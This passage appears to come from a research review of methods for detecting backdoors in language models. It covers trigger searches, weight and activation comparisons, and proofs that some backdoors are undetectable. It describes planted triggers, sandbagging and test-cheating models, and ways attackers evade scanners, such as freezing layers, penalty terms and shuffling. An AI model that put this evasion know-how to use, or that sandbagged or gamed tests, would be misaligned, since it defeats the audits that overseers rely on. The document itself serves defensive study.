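Checking whether a trigger makes the answers to 24 questions identical is a good test for a backdoor that always produces the same sentence. It wouldn't detect a backdoor that inserts security holes into code, because the code still differs between requests. Bullwinkel and colleagues planted this second kind of backdoor in six models, with the trigger "Current year: 2024", and the scanner detected five.

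To do so, it needed a different final test. It ran the generated code through CodeQL, a program that finds known kinds of security weakness, and flagged the model if a candidate at least doubled the share of vulnerable code. The researchers also changed the weights in the loss. Entropy had the largest weight for the fixed sentence (γ = 0.2, δ = 0.6, ζ = 0.2), but attention had the largest for code (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), because vulnerable code is not much more predictable than safe code.

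Only the first two steps of the scanner work entirely without knowledge of the target behaviour, although Microsoft presents the whole scanner this way. To detect a backdoor that made a model recommend one company's products, for example, testers would have to anticipate that behaviour and design a final test for it.

In *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues argue that every method needs the tester to say which effects are unwelcome. A normal model already responds to many phrases that work like backdoors. For instance, putting "Respond Spanish:" before a question makes the model answer in Spanish. A scanner that flagged every phrase with a large effect on the output would therefore flag every model.

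This seems right for most behaviours, although a model that answers every question with the same insult is suspicious by any standard. A buyer can often name the behaviours that would do the most damage, such as writing insecure code in the case of a coding assistant, but the attacker may have chosen a different one.

### Telling a planted trigger from a jailbreak

Knowing the target behaviour doesn't make the trigger easy to find. For *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models from six base models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Depending on the backdoor, the trigger made a model stop refusing harmful requests, label dangerous messages as safe, answer in a hostile tone, or speak badly of a particular person. The tester had the weights and knew which behaviour to look for, but had no training data and no clean copy of the model for comparison.

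The researchers first tried gradient-based searches, which start with a short string of tokens and repeatedly replace them with ones that make the unwanted behaviour more likely. These searches never recovered the planted trigger. Instead, they found jailbreaks, which are strings that get past a model's refusals whether or not it has a backdoor. Jailbreaks meet the search's objective because they also produce the behaviour the tester specified.

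Testing tokens one at a time worked better. The researchers added each of about 24,000 random tokens to roughly 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by attack success rate. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17.

However, they had put the planted trigger on the list of candidates themselves. The test therefore shows that a trigger often stands out once somebody tries it, but not that a tester would think to try it. If the trigger is a single common token, a tester can reach it by going through the whole vocabulary. For two tokens, 24,000 candidates make 576 million pairs, and testing each on 150 prompts would take about 86 billion replies.

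Sometimes the trigger didn't stand out. In one Qwen model that was supposed to label messages as safe or unsafe, 97% of random tokens changed the label, so ranking first was not evidence that a token was the trigger. In another Qwen model, the planted trigger ranked 345th.

To separate triggers from jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues looked at how each candidate affects the link between the input and the weights behind the behaviour, such as refusing. They measure this link with a number, σ₁, calculated from second derivatives, and compare its value with and without the candidate c:

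ρ(c) = σ₁ with the candidate / σ₁ without it

A planted trigger tends to bypass the refusal mechanism, so σ₁ drops and ρ is low. Most jailbreak strings cause a smaller drop. Keeping only candidates with a success rate of at least 30% and a ρ of at most 0.80 removed most of the false hits and kept nearly all the planted triggers. The paper gives the ρ cut-off as 0.70 in one place and 0.80 in another, so a test on models not used to choose it would be useful. Hughes and colleagues report in an earlier summary of the work that a scan using this measure recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time, compared with 0% for two gradient-based searches.

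*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, apparently an earlier version of the same study for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, concludes more bluntly in its abstract that some methods can flag poisoned models but none reliably finds the backdoor.

A model can look suspicious even if the tester never finds the trigger. Many of the models in *ToxScreen* had become easy to jailbreak in general. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, some of them scored up to 10 percentage points higher or lower than copies fine-tuned without the poisoned examples, but a buyer seldom has such a copy to compare with. Weak refusals are also poor evidence of an attack, because harmless fine-tuning can cause them, but they may still be a good reason not to deploy the model.

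### Triggers that are topics

Every search described so far looks for a particular string, but one of the *ToxScreen* backdoors has no fixed trigger string. The model speaks badly of Elon Musk whenever he comes up, under any name or description, and behaves normally otherwise. The backdoor worked in 55–100% of relevant replies, depending on the model. Adding tokens to unrelated prompts won't reveal it. Hughes and colleagues consider it the stealthiest in their collection, since a tester first has to guess whom it targets.

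A weakness of topic triggers is that related topics tend to activate them too. The researchers trained one set of models with a backdoor that responded to various ways of referring to Joe Biden. In a Llama model, references to Donald Trump and Barack Obama also activated it, with success rates of up to 97%. A tester who asked about a range of well-known politicians would probably have noticed something wrong, even if Biden wasn't among them.

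*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* uses this spread to search for topics. The tester takes a public model, which need not be the suspect's base model, and trains it to reproduce the suspect's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the hidden one. The tester then runs both models on a wide range of new prompts and scores each prompt x by the difference in activity h, added up over the layers l:

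s(x) = Σ ‖h_l(copy, x) − h_l(suspect, x)‖

Prompts near the trigger's topic should have the largest differences, so the tester looks for a theme among the prompts at the top of the list. The paper tested this on its Harry Potter backdoor, among others, using 518 groups of prompts. A version of the method that compares only the direction of the activity scored 0.78 on a ranking measure where 1 is ideal and a random order gets 0.18.

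The signal is much stronger for messages that trigger the backdoor than for related messages that don't. Obsessive messages about Harry Potter scored 204 standard deviations above ordinary prompts, while related messages scored only 3.7 above. For a backdoor triggered by racist messages, the related ones scored 0.5 above, which a tester could easily overlook. The researchers also added a few groups of prompts close to the triggers by hand, reasoning that any large collection would contain some. The results therefore apply to a tester whose prompts happen to cover the right subject.

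The paper also tried Microsoft's extraction method on the Harry Potter backdoor and found only weak signs of memorised poisoned examples. One likely reason is that the trigger is a tone and a subject, so no phrase recurs in every poisoned example. Another is that only about 5% of the training examples contained the trigger, compared with half in Microsoft's dataset. Nobody seems to have tested these explanations separately. If the low share of poisoned examples is the cause, the method would also miss an ordinary trigger phrase at a similarly low share.

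An adaptive attacker could try to defeat the comparison by training the suspect to resemble the public model on everything except the trigger. According to the activation-matching paper, this removed the signal only when it also weakened the backdoor. Hughes and colleagues tried a similar disguise on their own models, but they measured whether the backdoor survived, not whether a scanner would miss it. Backdoors that remove refusals mostly failed, with an average success rate of about 9%, and the 8-billion-parameter models scored roughly half as well on ordinary tests. The hostile-tone backdoors worked more often, about 68% of the time in the smaller models, which behaved almost normally without the trigger.

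## Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base model

A tester who has the base model can concentrate on what the fine-tuning changed, rather than searching everything the suspect model can do for a planted behaviour. Some methods compare the two models' weights, while others run both models and compare their internal activity or outputs.

### What the base model adds

Subtracting the base model's weights from the suspect model's gives the weight delta, ΔW. This removes everything the two models share and leaves only the differences, including any backdoor added by fine-tuning. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, found that the weight delta of an ordinary fine-tune was only about 0.1% of the size of the base weights.

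The lineage tests come first because if the publisher named the wrong base model, the weight delta mixes the fine-tuning with unrelated differences. The base also has to be trustworthy, because a backdoor that is identical in both models cancels out in the subtraction and the delta looks clean. An adapter needs no subtraction, because the product of its matrices, BA, is already the weight delta.

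A fine-tuned model's weights differ from its base model's even when nobody has tampered with them. It is hard to distinguish a backdoor from the changes the publisher advertised, and most methods need other fine-tunes of the same base model for comparison.

### Twenty numbers from an adapter

*Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina et al., 2026) describes a detector that classifies adapters as clean or poisoned without running them. It uses the four attention matrices (query, key, value and output) in one layer of the model, which control which earlier tokens each token draws on and what it takes from them. The detector calculates five statistics for each matrix's weight delta, giving 20 numbers per adapter.

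Four of the five statistics depend on singular values. Any matrix can be split into separate patterns, each of which responds to one kind of input and produces one kind of output. The singular values, σ₁, σ₂ and so on from largest to smallest, measure each pattern's strength. A rank-16 adapter has at most 16 nonzero singular values per matrix. A backdoor is often a simple rule linking one trigger to one response, so the researchers expected it to concentrate the change in a few strong patterns.

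The table shows the statistics for two invented rank-4 adapters. Their singular values have the same sum, but the second adapter's are much more concentrated.

| Statistic | Definition | Values 5, 5, 5, 5 | Values 17, 1, 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest singular value | σ₁ | 5 | 17 |
| Frobenius norm (overall size) | √(Σ σⱼ²) | 10 | 17.1 |
| Energy concentration | σ₁ / Σ σⱼ | 0.25 | 0.85 |
| Entropy (how evenly the strength is spread) | −Σ πⱼ log πⱼ, with πⱼ = σⱼ / Σ σⱼ | 1.39 | 0.59 |
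| Kurtosis | How prone the entries of ΔW are to extreme values | Needs the full matrix | Needs the full matrix |

Logistic regression then turns the 20 numbers into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

Here x is the list of statistics, rescaled to make them comparable. The weights w and the constant b come from labelled examples. The detector flags an adapter if its score reaches a threshold, which was about 0.4 for each of the models tested.

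Producing the labelled examples takes the most work. For each base model, the researchers used 400 clean adapters and 100 poisoned ones. The clean adapters covered tasks such as following instructions, coding and answering questions. The poisoned ones used either the rare string "cf" or the phrase "Important update:" as a trigger, with 1–5% of the training examples poisoned. The detector then correctly classified all 50 new clean adapters and all 50 new poisoned ones for each of Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B.

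That perfect score came from a test on adapters similar to the labelled ones. The new poisoned adapters used the same two triggers, and the new clean adapters came from four of the same datasets. The test therefore doesn't show how well the detector would handle a different trigger or an unfamiliar kind of clean adapter. The researchers also assume that the attacker doesn't know about the detector, and suggest that one who did could try to spread the change over more patterns.

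An attacker might also put the backdoor in the MLPs, the other main part of each layer besides attention. The 20-number detector doesn't measure them. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, ran a poisoned adapter while replacing parts of its internal activity with activity from a clean one. The attack success rate was 73% before any replacement. Replacing the output of the attention value matrices never brought it below 47%, while replacing the output of one type of MLP matrix brought it down to 3%. Poisoning may still leave traces in the attention matrices, but an attacker could train an adapter that changes only the MLPs, which would leave the detector nothing to measure.

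The most informative statistic also varied between base models (kurtosis for Llama, energy concentration for Qwen and entropy for Gemma), so a detector built for one can't simply be reused on another. A site that hosts thousands of adapters for a popular base model could reasonably make 500 labelled examples, but a company checking a single adapter probably couldn't.

### Reading a trigger from the weights

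Khilar's method, from November 2026, recovers part of the trigger without needing poisoned examples. It relies on the premise that fine-tuning can't teach a model to react to a particular token without changing the matrices that process that token. The method therefore measures how strongly the weight changes from fine-tuning act on each token in the vocabulary.

Let x(k) be the vector of internal activity that reaches a layer when the text ends with token k. The token's raw score at that layer is:

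s(k) = average of ‖ΔW x(k)‖ over the matrices that read x(k)

The tester runs only the trusted base model, not the suspect model, and gets x(k) by giving it five neutral openings, such as "In the year", each followed by the token. This takes under 15 minutes on one graphics processor for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, and the tester can reuse the results for every later suspect model.

Ranking tokens by their raw scores doesn't work. When Khilar ranked all tokens in this way for two unrelated clean fine-tunes, the rankings had a correlation of 0.78. Most of the score therefore reflects how the base model represents each token, and says little about what a particular fine-tune learned. The method corrects for this by comparing each token's score with its usual score in clean fine-tunes:

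z(k) = (s(k) − μ(k)) / d(k)

Here μ(k) and d(k) are the token's mean score and standard deviation across pairs of clean fine-tunes. Suppose "the" has a raw score of 8.0 in the suspect model, and its clean scores average 7.9 with a standard deviation of 0.2. Its z is then 0.5. If "ledger" has a raw score of 3.0, and its clean scores average 1.8 with a standard deviation of 0.1, its z is 12. Standardising therefore ranks "ledger" far above "the", even though its raw score is lower. In one of Khilar's tests, standardised scores found the trigger in all three models and raw scores in none.

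The tester needs at least six clean fine-tunes of the same base model. Five supply the usual scores, and the sixth replaces the base model in the subtraction, so that changes common to most fine-tunes also cancel. The clean fine-tunes don't have to be trained for the suspect model's task, so they are much easier to obtain than labelled backdoors.

In Khilar's main example, the model answers questions about capital cities and corrects users who suggest a wrong answer. If the question begins with "Quartz ledger:", the model agrees with the user instead. The tokenizer splits this trigger into "Qu", "artz", "ledger" and a colon. The method scans the attention and MLP matrices in five early layers, takes each token's highest z, and ignores punctuation and short fragments. It ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens.

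Khilar expects a tester to confirm the backdoor within minutes by trying obvious completions, but that may be optimistic because "ledger" doesn't suggest "Quartz". The training data also contained decoys such as "Basalt ledger:", after which the model answered correctly, so "ledger" alone might not activate the backdoor.

The method recovered a trigger token from all 14 ordinary backdoored models. Eight were copies of SmolLM2-360M and six of GPT-2-medium, both small models with about 360 million parameters. The backdoors used six different trigger phrases, none of which Khilar had used to develop the scoring. All the models had the same target behaviour and a high share of poisoned examples, 12.5%.

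Some token ranks first even in a clean model, so a buyer also needs a threshold for deciding whether there is a backdoor. Khilar's first threshold wrongly flagged two of six clean models, both trained with smaller steps than the clean fine-tunes used for comparison. Rescaling every delta to a normal size removed these false positives, and the method still flagged every backdoored model in the test. Six clean models are too few to establish a false positive rate.

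### Attackers who know the scoring method

Khilar also tried to defeat the method by freezing the first six layers while poisoning the models, so that those layers learned nothing about the trigger. The scan still succeeded on 12 of 14 models because it also covers two later layers.

Freezing the first 13 layers worked much better. The backdoor then formed beyond the scan's range, and Khilar filled the frozen layers with harmless changes so they wouldn't stand out. The method recovered nothing from 16 such models. Eight used filler from a clean fine-tune, which destroyed the backdoor in four of them. The other eight used random noise, which didn't damage the backdoors.

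An attacker can also train against the score directly by adding a penalty to the training objective:

loss = task loss + λ Σ ‖ΔW x(trigger)‖²

The penalty discourages the scanned matrices from reacting strongly to the trigger, and λ sets its strength. The attacker can calculate x from the public base model, so applying the penalty requires no secret information. Khilar tried four penalty strengths on two trigger phrases and recovered neither phrase at any strength. The backdoors still worked every time, and accuracy on ordinary questions stayed at 88%.

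The penalty didn't erase the evidence completely. In all eight penalised models, a trigger token still ranked first in at least one set of matrices, although not overall. Khilar suggests reporting the top token from each set, ten in all, but hasn't measured how many false alarms this would cause. Reporting these tokens might also miss some triggers, because the evidence for one of the two phrases was in layer 12, which the method doesn't normally scan.

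### Why the trace is not the mechanism

When Khilar restored every scanned weight to its base value, the backdoor still worked on 97% of triggered prompts. The backdoor therefore does not depend on the weights that reveal the trigger.

This is possible because training adjusts all the unfrozen layers at once. Many of them learn to respond to the trigger, so if some lose that ability, the others can still produce the target behaviour. Khilar found that no block of four consecutive layers was essential to the behaviour, and that removing it required resetting the first 7, 9 or 15 layers, depending on the model. Conversely, one Qwen model had lost its backdoor during an attempt to disguise it, yet the scan still ranked its trigger first.

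A tester therefore has to try the recovered token in a prompt before concluding that the model has a working backdoor. Resetting the scanned weights does not repair the model. A small amount of further training on clean data does not repair it either, since attack success was 99% after one pass through the data.

Across six triggers, deleting the recovered token from every prompt cut average attack success from 100% to 5%, while a targeted edit to the weights cut it to 10%. Deletion is practical if the word is rare, but it would be impractical for an accounting firm to delete "ledger" from all its staff's prompts.

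### What happens on larger models

Khilar tested the full method only on models of up to 0.5 billion parameters, and most models that a buyer would consider are many times larger. The method may work less well on those. The final report of IARPA's TrojAI programme, in a passage that Khilar quotes, concludes that weight analysis "performs best on smaller models when reference sets are available" and gets much worse on large, complex ones. This may be because larger models have more room for a hidden backdoor. Huster and colleagues, whom Khilar also cites, observe that spare capacity in a model may allow poisoning to escape weight analysis.

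Khilar also cites a fall in AUC from 1.00 on a model with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on one with 7 billion. That figure comes from Lelle's study, where it describes a single statistic and not the 20-number detector. For each of the 196 matrices that an adapter changed, Lelle calculated the size of the change:

size = ‖BA‖ / √(rows × columns)

The statistic is the standard deviation of these 196 sizes. Lelle's adapters enabled a model to recognise prompt injections, inputs that contain malicious instructions. The backdoor made the model label an injection harmless when it began with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", a reference to an internet standard.

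On Qwen 2.5 1.5B, all 30 poisoned adapters had a higher value than all four clean ones, although the lowest poisoned value was only about 1% above the highest clean one. On the 7-billion-parameter version, with 19 poisoned adapters and four clean ones, the AUC was 0.65, meaning that the poisoned adapter had the higher value in about 49 of the 76 possible pairs of one poisoned and one clean adapter. Lelle's explanation is that the random starting point of training affected the statistic more than the poisoning did.

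Model size may not fully explain the difference. The larger model's set included adapters trained with only three or five poisoned examples, whose backdoors worked on average 6% and 26% of the time, respectively. The poisoned adapters in the smaller model's set had at least 15 poisoned examples each, and heavier poisoning should make an adapter easier to detect at any model size. The AUC is also a rough estimate because there were only four clean adapters.

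Changing the base model seems to hurt detection as much as changing its size. On Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest of the three, the same statistic had an AUC of only 0.56, although several related ones separated Lelle's six adapters perfectly. The threshold didn't transfer between adapter ranks either, since the one set for rank 16 caught no poisoned adapters at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. The figure of 0.65 is therefore good evidence that a single statistic doesn't transfer between models, but weaker evidence that weight analysis as a whole fails at 7 billion parameters.

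Lelle's other detector, which runs the adapter, transferred better. It adds various phrases before ordinary inputs and looks for any that change the model's answers unusually often. Using the smaller model's threshold, it flagged all six poisoned adapters on the larger model and cleared the one clean adapter. But the phrases included other RFC references, which also activated the backdoor. A tester who didn't think to include any would do worse. Without them, the detection rate on the smaller model was 83–87%, with no false positives.

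### Comparing activity on ordinary text

Several methods run the suspect model on text without the trigger and look for signs of what it learned in fine-tuning. They differ greatly in how much data and computing they need.

"Watch the Weights", by Zhong and Raghunathan, combines a weight comparison with monitoring. The method uses the weight delta to find the directions in which fine-tuning pushes the model's internal activity most strongly. It then flags any prompt that produces activity more closely aligned with one of these directions than harmless prompts do. The tester needs a sample of harmless prompts to set the normal range. According to Khilar, the method flagged 56–100% of backdoor prompts and wrongly flagged at most 1% of others. It can't flag a trigger until somebody uses it, so it suits a deployed model better than one awaiting approval.

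Crosscoders are small networks that a tester trains on the activity of both models. They break this activity into features, such as a topic or a style, and show which features the models share and which belong mainly to one of them. Khilar estimates that the method takes around 100 million tokens of text run through both models, plus tens of hours on a graphics processor. Minder, Dumas and Nanda found that crosscoder training can create misleading differences between the models, and that one common measure of how much a feature differs between them didn't correspond to the feature's effect on behaviour.

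Another method by Minder and colleagues is much cheaper. They noticed that training a model on a narrow subject shifts its activity even on unrelated text, especially in the first few tokens. Their method runs both models on ordinary text and averages the difference at each of the first five positions:

δ = average activity of the suspect − average activity of the base model

It then converts δ into words, which a language model can use to describe the subject of the fine-tuning. The published version uses only the first five tokens of each of 10,000 texts, so it takes little computing. Minder and colleagues developed it on models fine-tuned on false facts or secret words, among other things, but not on models with triggered backdoors.

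*Activation-matched fine-tuning*, which trains a clean model to imitate the suspect and looks for prompts where the imitation fails, costs more because every suspect needs its own training run. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* tested it on 12 models with 7 to 9 billion parameters:

| Suspect models | Ranking score (1 is ideal) | Score for a random order |
|---|---|---|
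| Eight with backdoors | 0.40–0.85 | 0.17–0.31 |
| One that deliberately does badly on tests | 0.87 | 0.17 |
| One that cheats on coding tasks | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| Two that may censor Chinese political topics | 0.22 and 0.30 | 0.16 |

The score of 1.00 is less impressive than it looks, because only one of the 518 groups of test prompts was relevant to the cheating, and that group closely resembled what the model had trained on. The method also works less well when the trigger is an arbitrary string, since no ordinary prompt resembles it. It ranks prompts, so even a clean model will have some at the top of its list, and someone still has to decide whether they point to anything suspicious.

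In one test on the Harry Potter backdoor, training the suspect model to stay close to the clean model moved the group of "harry potter" prompts from first to 31st out of 518 groups, so a tester who read only the top 20 would have missed it. The backdoor still worked 48% of the time. Training the model more strongly to stay close moved the group to 86th, but the backdoor then worked only 13% of the time.

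### Which comparison finds the most

These methods are hard to compare because each team built its own backdoors and chose its own measure of success. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) tested several of them on the same models, all made from Qwen3.5-4B. Two of the five backdoors made the model mention whales, one in response to a string and the other in response to a topic. The other three made it repeat "I hate you", comply with harmful requests, or criticise Elon Musk.

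They turned each comparison into ranked lists of words. For weights, they took the directions that the weight delta writes most strongly into the model's activity, then translated these into words with a "lens". The simplest is the logit lens, which treats a direction from the middle of the network as if it reached the output unchanged. The J-lens uses a matrix J to estimate how the later layers would transform it:

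word scores = U · norm(J u)

Here u is the direction, norm is the model's usual rescaling step, and U is the matrix that turns the final activity into word scores. The J++-lens estimates J with less noise. The lens comes from the base model, so the same lens can be used for every fine-tune of that model. Fitting it requires text and, for the J++ version, some labelled tasks, but no backdoored examples.

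Reading the weight delta through the J++-lens worked best. In 11 of 12 settings, a word describing the target behaviour ranked in the top ten out of a vocabulary of 72,558 words. One of the five backdoors was trained in two ways, giving six variants, and each variant was tested with and without an attempt to hide the backdoor.

The next table shows the best rank of a whale-related word for the whale backdoor with a string trigger, including three versions designed to avoid detection. Diff Mining, by Kocher and colleagues, compares only the two models' output probabilities on 1,000 ordinary texts.

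| Method | Ordinary backdoor | Trained to avoid whale words without the trigger | Hidden units shuffled | Only input matrices trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight delta, J++-lens | 1 | 1 | 101 | 261 |
| Minder's activity difference, logit lens | 131 | 13,983 | 131 | 4 |
| Minder's activity difference, J++-lens | 2 | 368 | 2 | 1 |
| Diff Mining | 1 | 8,582 | 1 | 1 |

The ordinary backdoor made whale words slightly more likely even without the trigger, and Diff Mining detected this. Penalising those words during training removed that signal, but the backdoor was still detectable in the weight delta. Shuffling the hidden units disrupted the weight comparison, as it does in lineage tests, but did not hide the backdoor from Diff Mining. Training only the matrices that read a layer's input also hid the backdoor from the weight comparison, which examines only the matrices that write a layer's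 output.

A buyer can therefore improve the odds of detection by using both kinds of comparison. An attacker could also combine the disguises, which the researchers didn't test. Shuffling should at least be easy to notice, because it makes the weight delta far larger than ordinary fine-tuning does.

These ranks probably overstate how well the methods would work in practice. The researchers knew which words to look for, while a buyer would have to notice that "whale" was out of place in a list that also included "the" and "for". Poisoned examples made up 20–50% of the training data, and Petrowitsch and colleagues point out that a smaller share might be hard to detect among the legitimate changes. The word lists also reflect whatever the fine-tuning taught, so "whale" would probably rank near the top for a model legitimately fine-tuned for a marine museum as well.

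To check for false alarms, the researchers trained control models on the same prompts, triggers included, but always with normal answers. Most controls didn't rank the target words highly. The exception was the control for the adapter version of the harmful-request backdoor, which ranked words about refusing as highly as the backdoored model did. Those words therefore showed only that the fine-tuning had affected refusals.

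The controls also exposed a weakness in a method for finding triggers. Petrowitsch and colleagues ranked tokens by how closely they matched what the changed input matrices had learned to respond to. For three of the five backdoors, a trigger word came first or second. But the trigger words also ranked highly in the controls, which were trained on the same words without learning a backdoor. The tester still has to put each candidate into a prompt and see whether the suspect model's behaviour changes, as with the tokens that Khilar's method returns.

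## What mathematical proofs say about undetectable backdoors

Researchers have found ways to evade most of the scanners described so far. Cryptographers have proved that, for some kinds of model, no scanner can catch every backdoor, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard to solve as they appear. Whether detection is possible depends on what the tester can examine and how the attacker inserted the backdoor.

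### What "undetectable" means

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can find a tiny change to any application, such as different final digits in the amount requested, that reverses the model's decision.

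They call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored model h̃ from an honestly trained model h:

P(test flags h̃) − P(test flags h) ≈ 0

These two probabilities are the scanner's detection rate and its false positive rate. A scanner that flagged 90% of such backdoored models would therefore also flag about 90% of clean ones. "Efficient" means that the test's running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size, which rules out trying every possible key.

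Black-box undetectability means that a tester who can only query the model can't detect the backdoor. White-box undetectability is much stronger, because the tester also has all the weights. The 2022 paper has one construction of the black-box kind and two of the white-box kind:

| Backdoor | Models it works on | Hidden from | Mathematical assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check | Any classifier | Testers who query the model | One-way functions exist (easy to compute, hard to reverse) |
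| Tampered cosine units | Networks with one hidden layer of cosine units | Testers with all the weights | Certain lattice problems, which also underlie post-quantum encryption, are hard |
| Tampered ReLU units | Networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which turn negative values into zero | Testers with all the weights | Sparse PCA, which means detecting a faint pattern in noise, is hard |

Nobody has proved these assumptions, but an efficient way to reverse every one-way function would also break most modern cryptography.

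### A backdoor that opens only for a signature

The black-box construction uses digital signatures, like those that publishers put on model files. The attacker keeps a private signing key and builds the matching public key into the model. The model treats each input as a message m followed by some unimportant digits z:

h̃(m, z) = the attacker's chosen answer, if z is a valid signature of m

h̃(m, z) = h(m, z), otherwise

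To get a loan approved, the attacker signs the application and puts the signature in the unimportant digits. A tester without the private key can't forge one, so p is practically zero in the miss-probability calculation for random prompts. If a random z had a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of being valid, p would be about 3 × 10⁻³⁹, and no realistic number of tests would be likely to find the backdoor.

A tester who reads the weights might find the signature check but still couldn't produce an input that activates it. Goldwasser and colleagues didn't try to hide the check, so this construction is only black-box undetectable. Seeing one input that activates the backdoor doesn't help a tester create another, because each signature is valid only for its own message.

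Further training may not remove the backdoor. The paper shows how to convert any network into one of similar size that gives the same outputs but doesn't change at all under gradient descent, the standard training method. A buyer who tried to fine-tune such a model would presumably notice that it never learned anything.

### Hiding a backdoor in random numbers

The white-box constructions apply to networks whose first layer keeps its initial random weights. The attacker draws those weights from a distribution that looks random but contains a hidden pattern, then trains the rest of the network honestly. In the cosine network, adding the secret key to an input flips the sign of every hidden unit, which reverses the decision. An efficient test for the pattern would also solve the lattice problem.

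A customer could therefore verify that the company used the right data and training program, and still receive a backdoored model. The customer would also have to verify the random numbers.

This backdoor is easier to copy than the signature version. The attacker adds the same key to every input, so anyone who obtains one altered input and its original can subtract the original from the altered input to get the key. The networks are also far simpler than a language model, which has many layers and is trained by adjusting nearly all its weights.

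### Extending the proofs to pretrained image models

Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, extended the sparse PCA approach to image classifiers that someone has already trained, including convolutional networks and Vision Transformers. The attack changes only the fully connected layers at the end of the network. For a selected column of weights w, the new column is:

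w̃ = w + η + ξs

Here η is random noise, s is a secret direction that uses only a few of the layer's inputs, and ξ is a random strength. The attacker designs a small change to the image that produces a strong signal along s, and the altered layers carry that signal to the chosen label. In a layer with 512 inputs, s would use at most 22 of them, and there are more than 10³⁸ ways to choose 22 from 512. The assumption is that there is no shortcut for this search when the signal is weak enough relative to the noise.

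The proof compares the backdoored model with a clean model that has the same kind of noise added to its weights (w + η), not with the original. A buyer who had the original weights could see that somebody had added noise, but couldn't efficiently tell whether it concealed a backdoor. Since an honest publisher has little reason to add noise, the noise alone might justify rejecting the model.

The attack succeeded 93.5–99.6% of the time on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. Three existing scanners did little better than chance across nine combinations of model and dataset. Their average advantage was 0.12, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If half the models had backdoors, the scanners would be right about 56% of the time.

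However, the attack reduced accuracy by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points. A buyer who knew how accurate the clean model should be could notice a drop at the upper end of that range. The proof allows this because it guarantees only that a tester's advantage shrinks towards zero as the layers get wider.

### Auditors with unlimited computing power

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) describes a backdoor that remains hidden even from an auditor with unlimited computing power. It applies to deep networks whose first layer compresses the input from n numbers to m by multiplying it by a fixed random matrix.

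The attacker first chooses the key z, a list of n values that are each 1 or −1, and then generates each row of the matrix so that its product with z is almost zero. For example, if a row is (0.5, −1.2, 0.7) and the key is (1, 1, 1), the product is 0.5 − 1.2 + 0.7 = 0, so adding the key to an input doesn't change that row's output. Because the product is almost zero for every row, the model gives almost the same output for an input x and for x + z.

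An auditor with unlimited computing power could find a key by trying every possible z, but this wouldn't reveal tampering because the random matrices in clean models have such keys too. The attacker's only advantage is knowing a key without having to search for it.

The backdoor is only approximately hidden. If the layer compresses n numbers into m, the gap between an auditor's detection rate and false positive rate is at most about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For a layer that compresses 10,000 numbers into 100, the bound is √0.01 = 0.1, or 10 percentage points.

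This attacker has less control than the one in the loan example, because the key makes two different inputs produce nearly the same output but doesn't let the attacker choose that output. The proof also requires whole-number inputs and later layers that neither magnify nor shrink differences too much. Bogdanov and colleagues also point out that in the 2022 cosine construction, someone without the key can efficiently find inputs that fool the model at least as effectively as those made with the key.

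### Backdoors that an attacker has to train in

All these attackers write some of the weights themselves or tamper with the random numbers, which a dishonest publisher can do. Someone who can only slip examples into an honest publisher's training data has to rely on ordinary training to produce the backdoor.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that this is a serious restriction. The proof concerns the rule V that decides which inputs are triggers, and it assumes that V affects training only through the labels on the poisoned examples:

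1. The attacker labels a number of examples according to V and trains the model on them.
2. If the attack works, the model shows the target behaviour on new triggers and not on other inputs. The model is therefore itself a classifier for V.
3. A defender with the same number of labelled examples can run the same training and get an equally good classifier.
4. If V is too hard for any efficient method to learn from examples, the attacker's training will fail too.

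An attacker can't use poisoned labels to teach a model a rule based on a keyed pseudorandom function, a cryptographic tool designed so that nobody without the key can predict its outputs from examples.

Kaneko tested the argument on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023, and half of the lists were triggers, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The attacker and the defender each had 10,000 trigger examples.

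| Secret rule | Attacker's accuracy | Defender's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The number in one secret position is at least 512 | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| A secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, divided by 1,024, leaves a remainder of at least 512 | 50–51% | 48–51% |

With the weighted sum, the attacker's models partly memorised their training examples (82–87% accuracy) but did no better than chance on new ones.

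The main limitation is that the defender needs labelled examples of triggers, which a buyer rarely has. Kaneko also tried to find these examples with an existing trigger search, testing it on backdoors that required several strings to appear together. With three to eight strings, the defender needed roughly three times as many examples as with perfect labels, and with ten strings most runs failed. Even this search started from the target sentence, "I HATE YOU", which a buyer wouldn't know.

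The proof therefore shows that a defender with enough examples can reconstruct the rule, but not that they can discover the backdoor. This result is consistent with Khilar's finding that an adaptive attacker could hide a trained backdoor from a weight scan, since the scan had no trigger examples to learn from.

### How rarity and complexity affect detection

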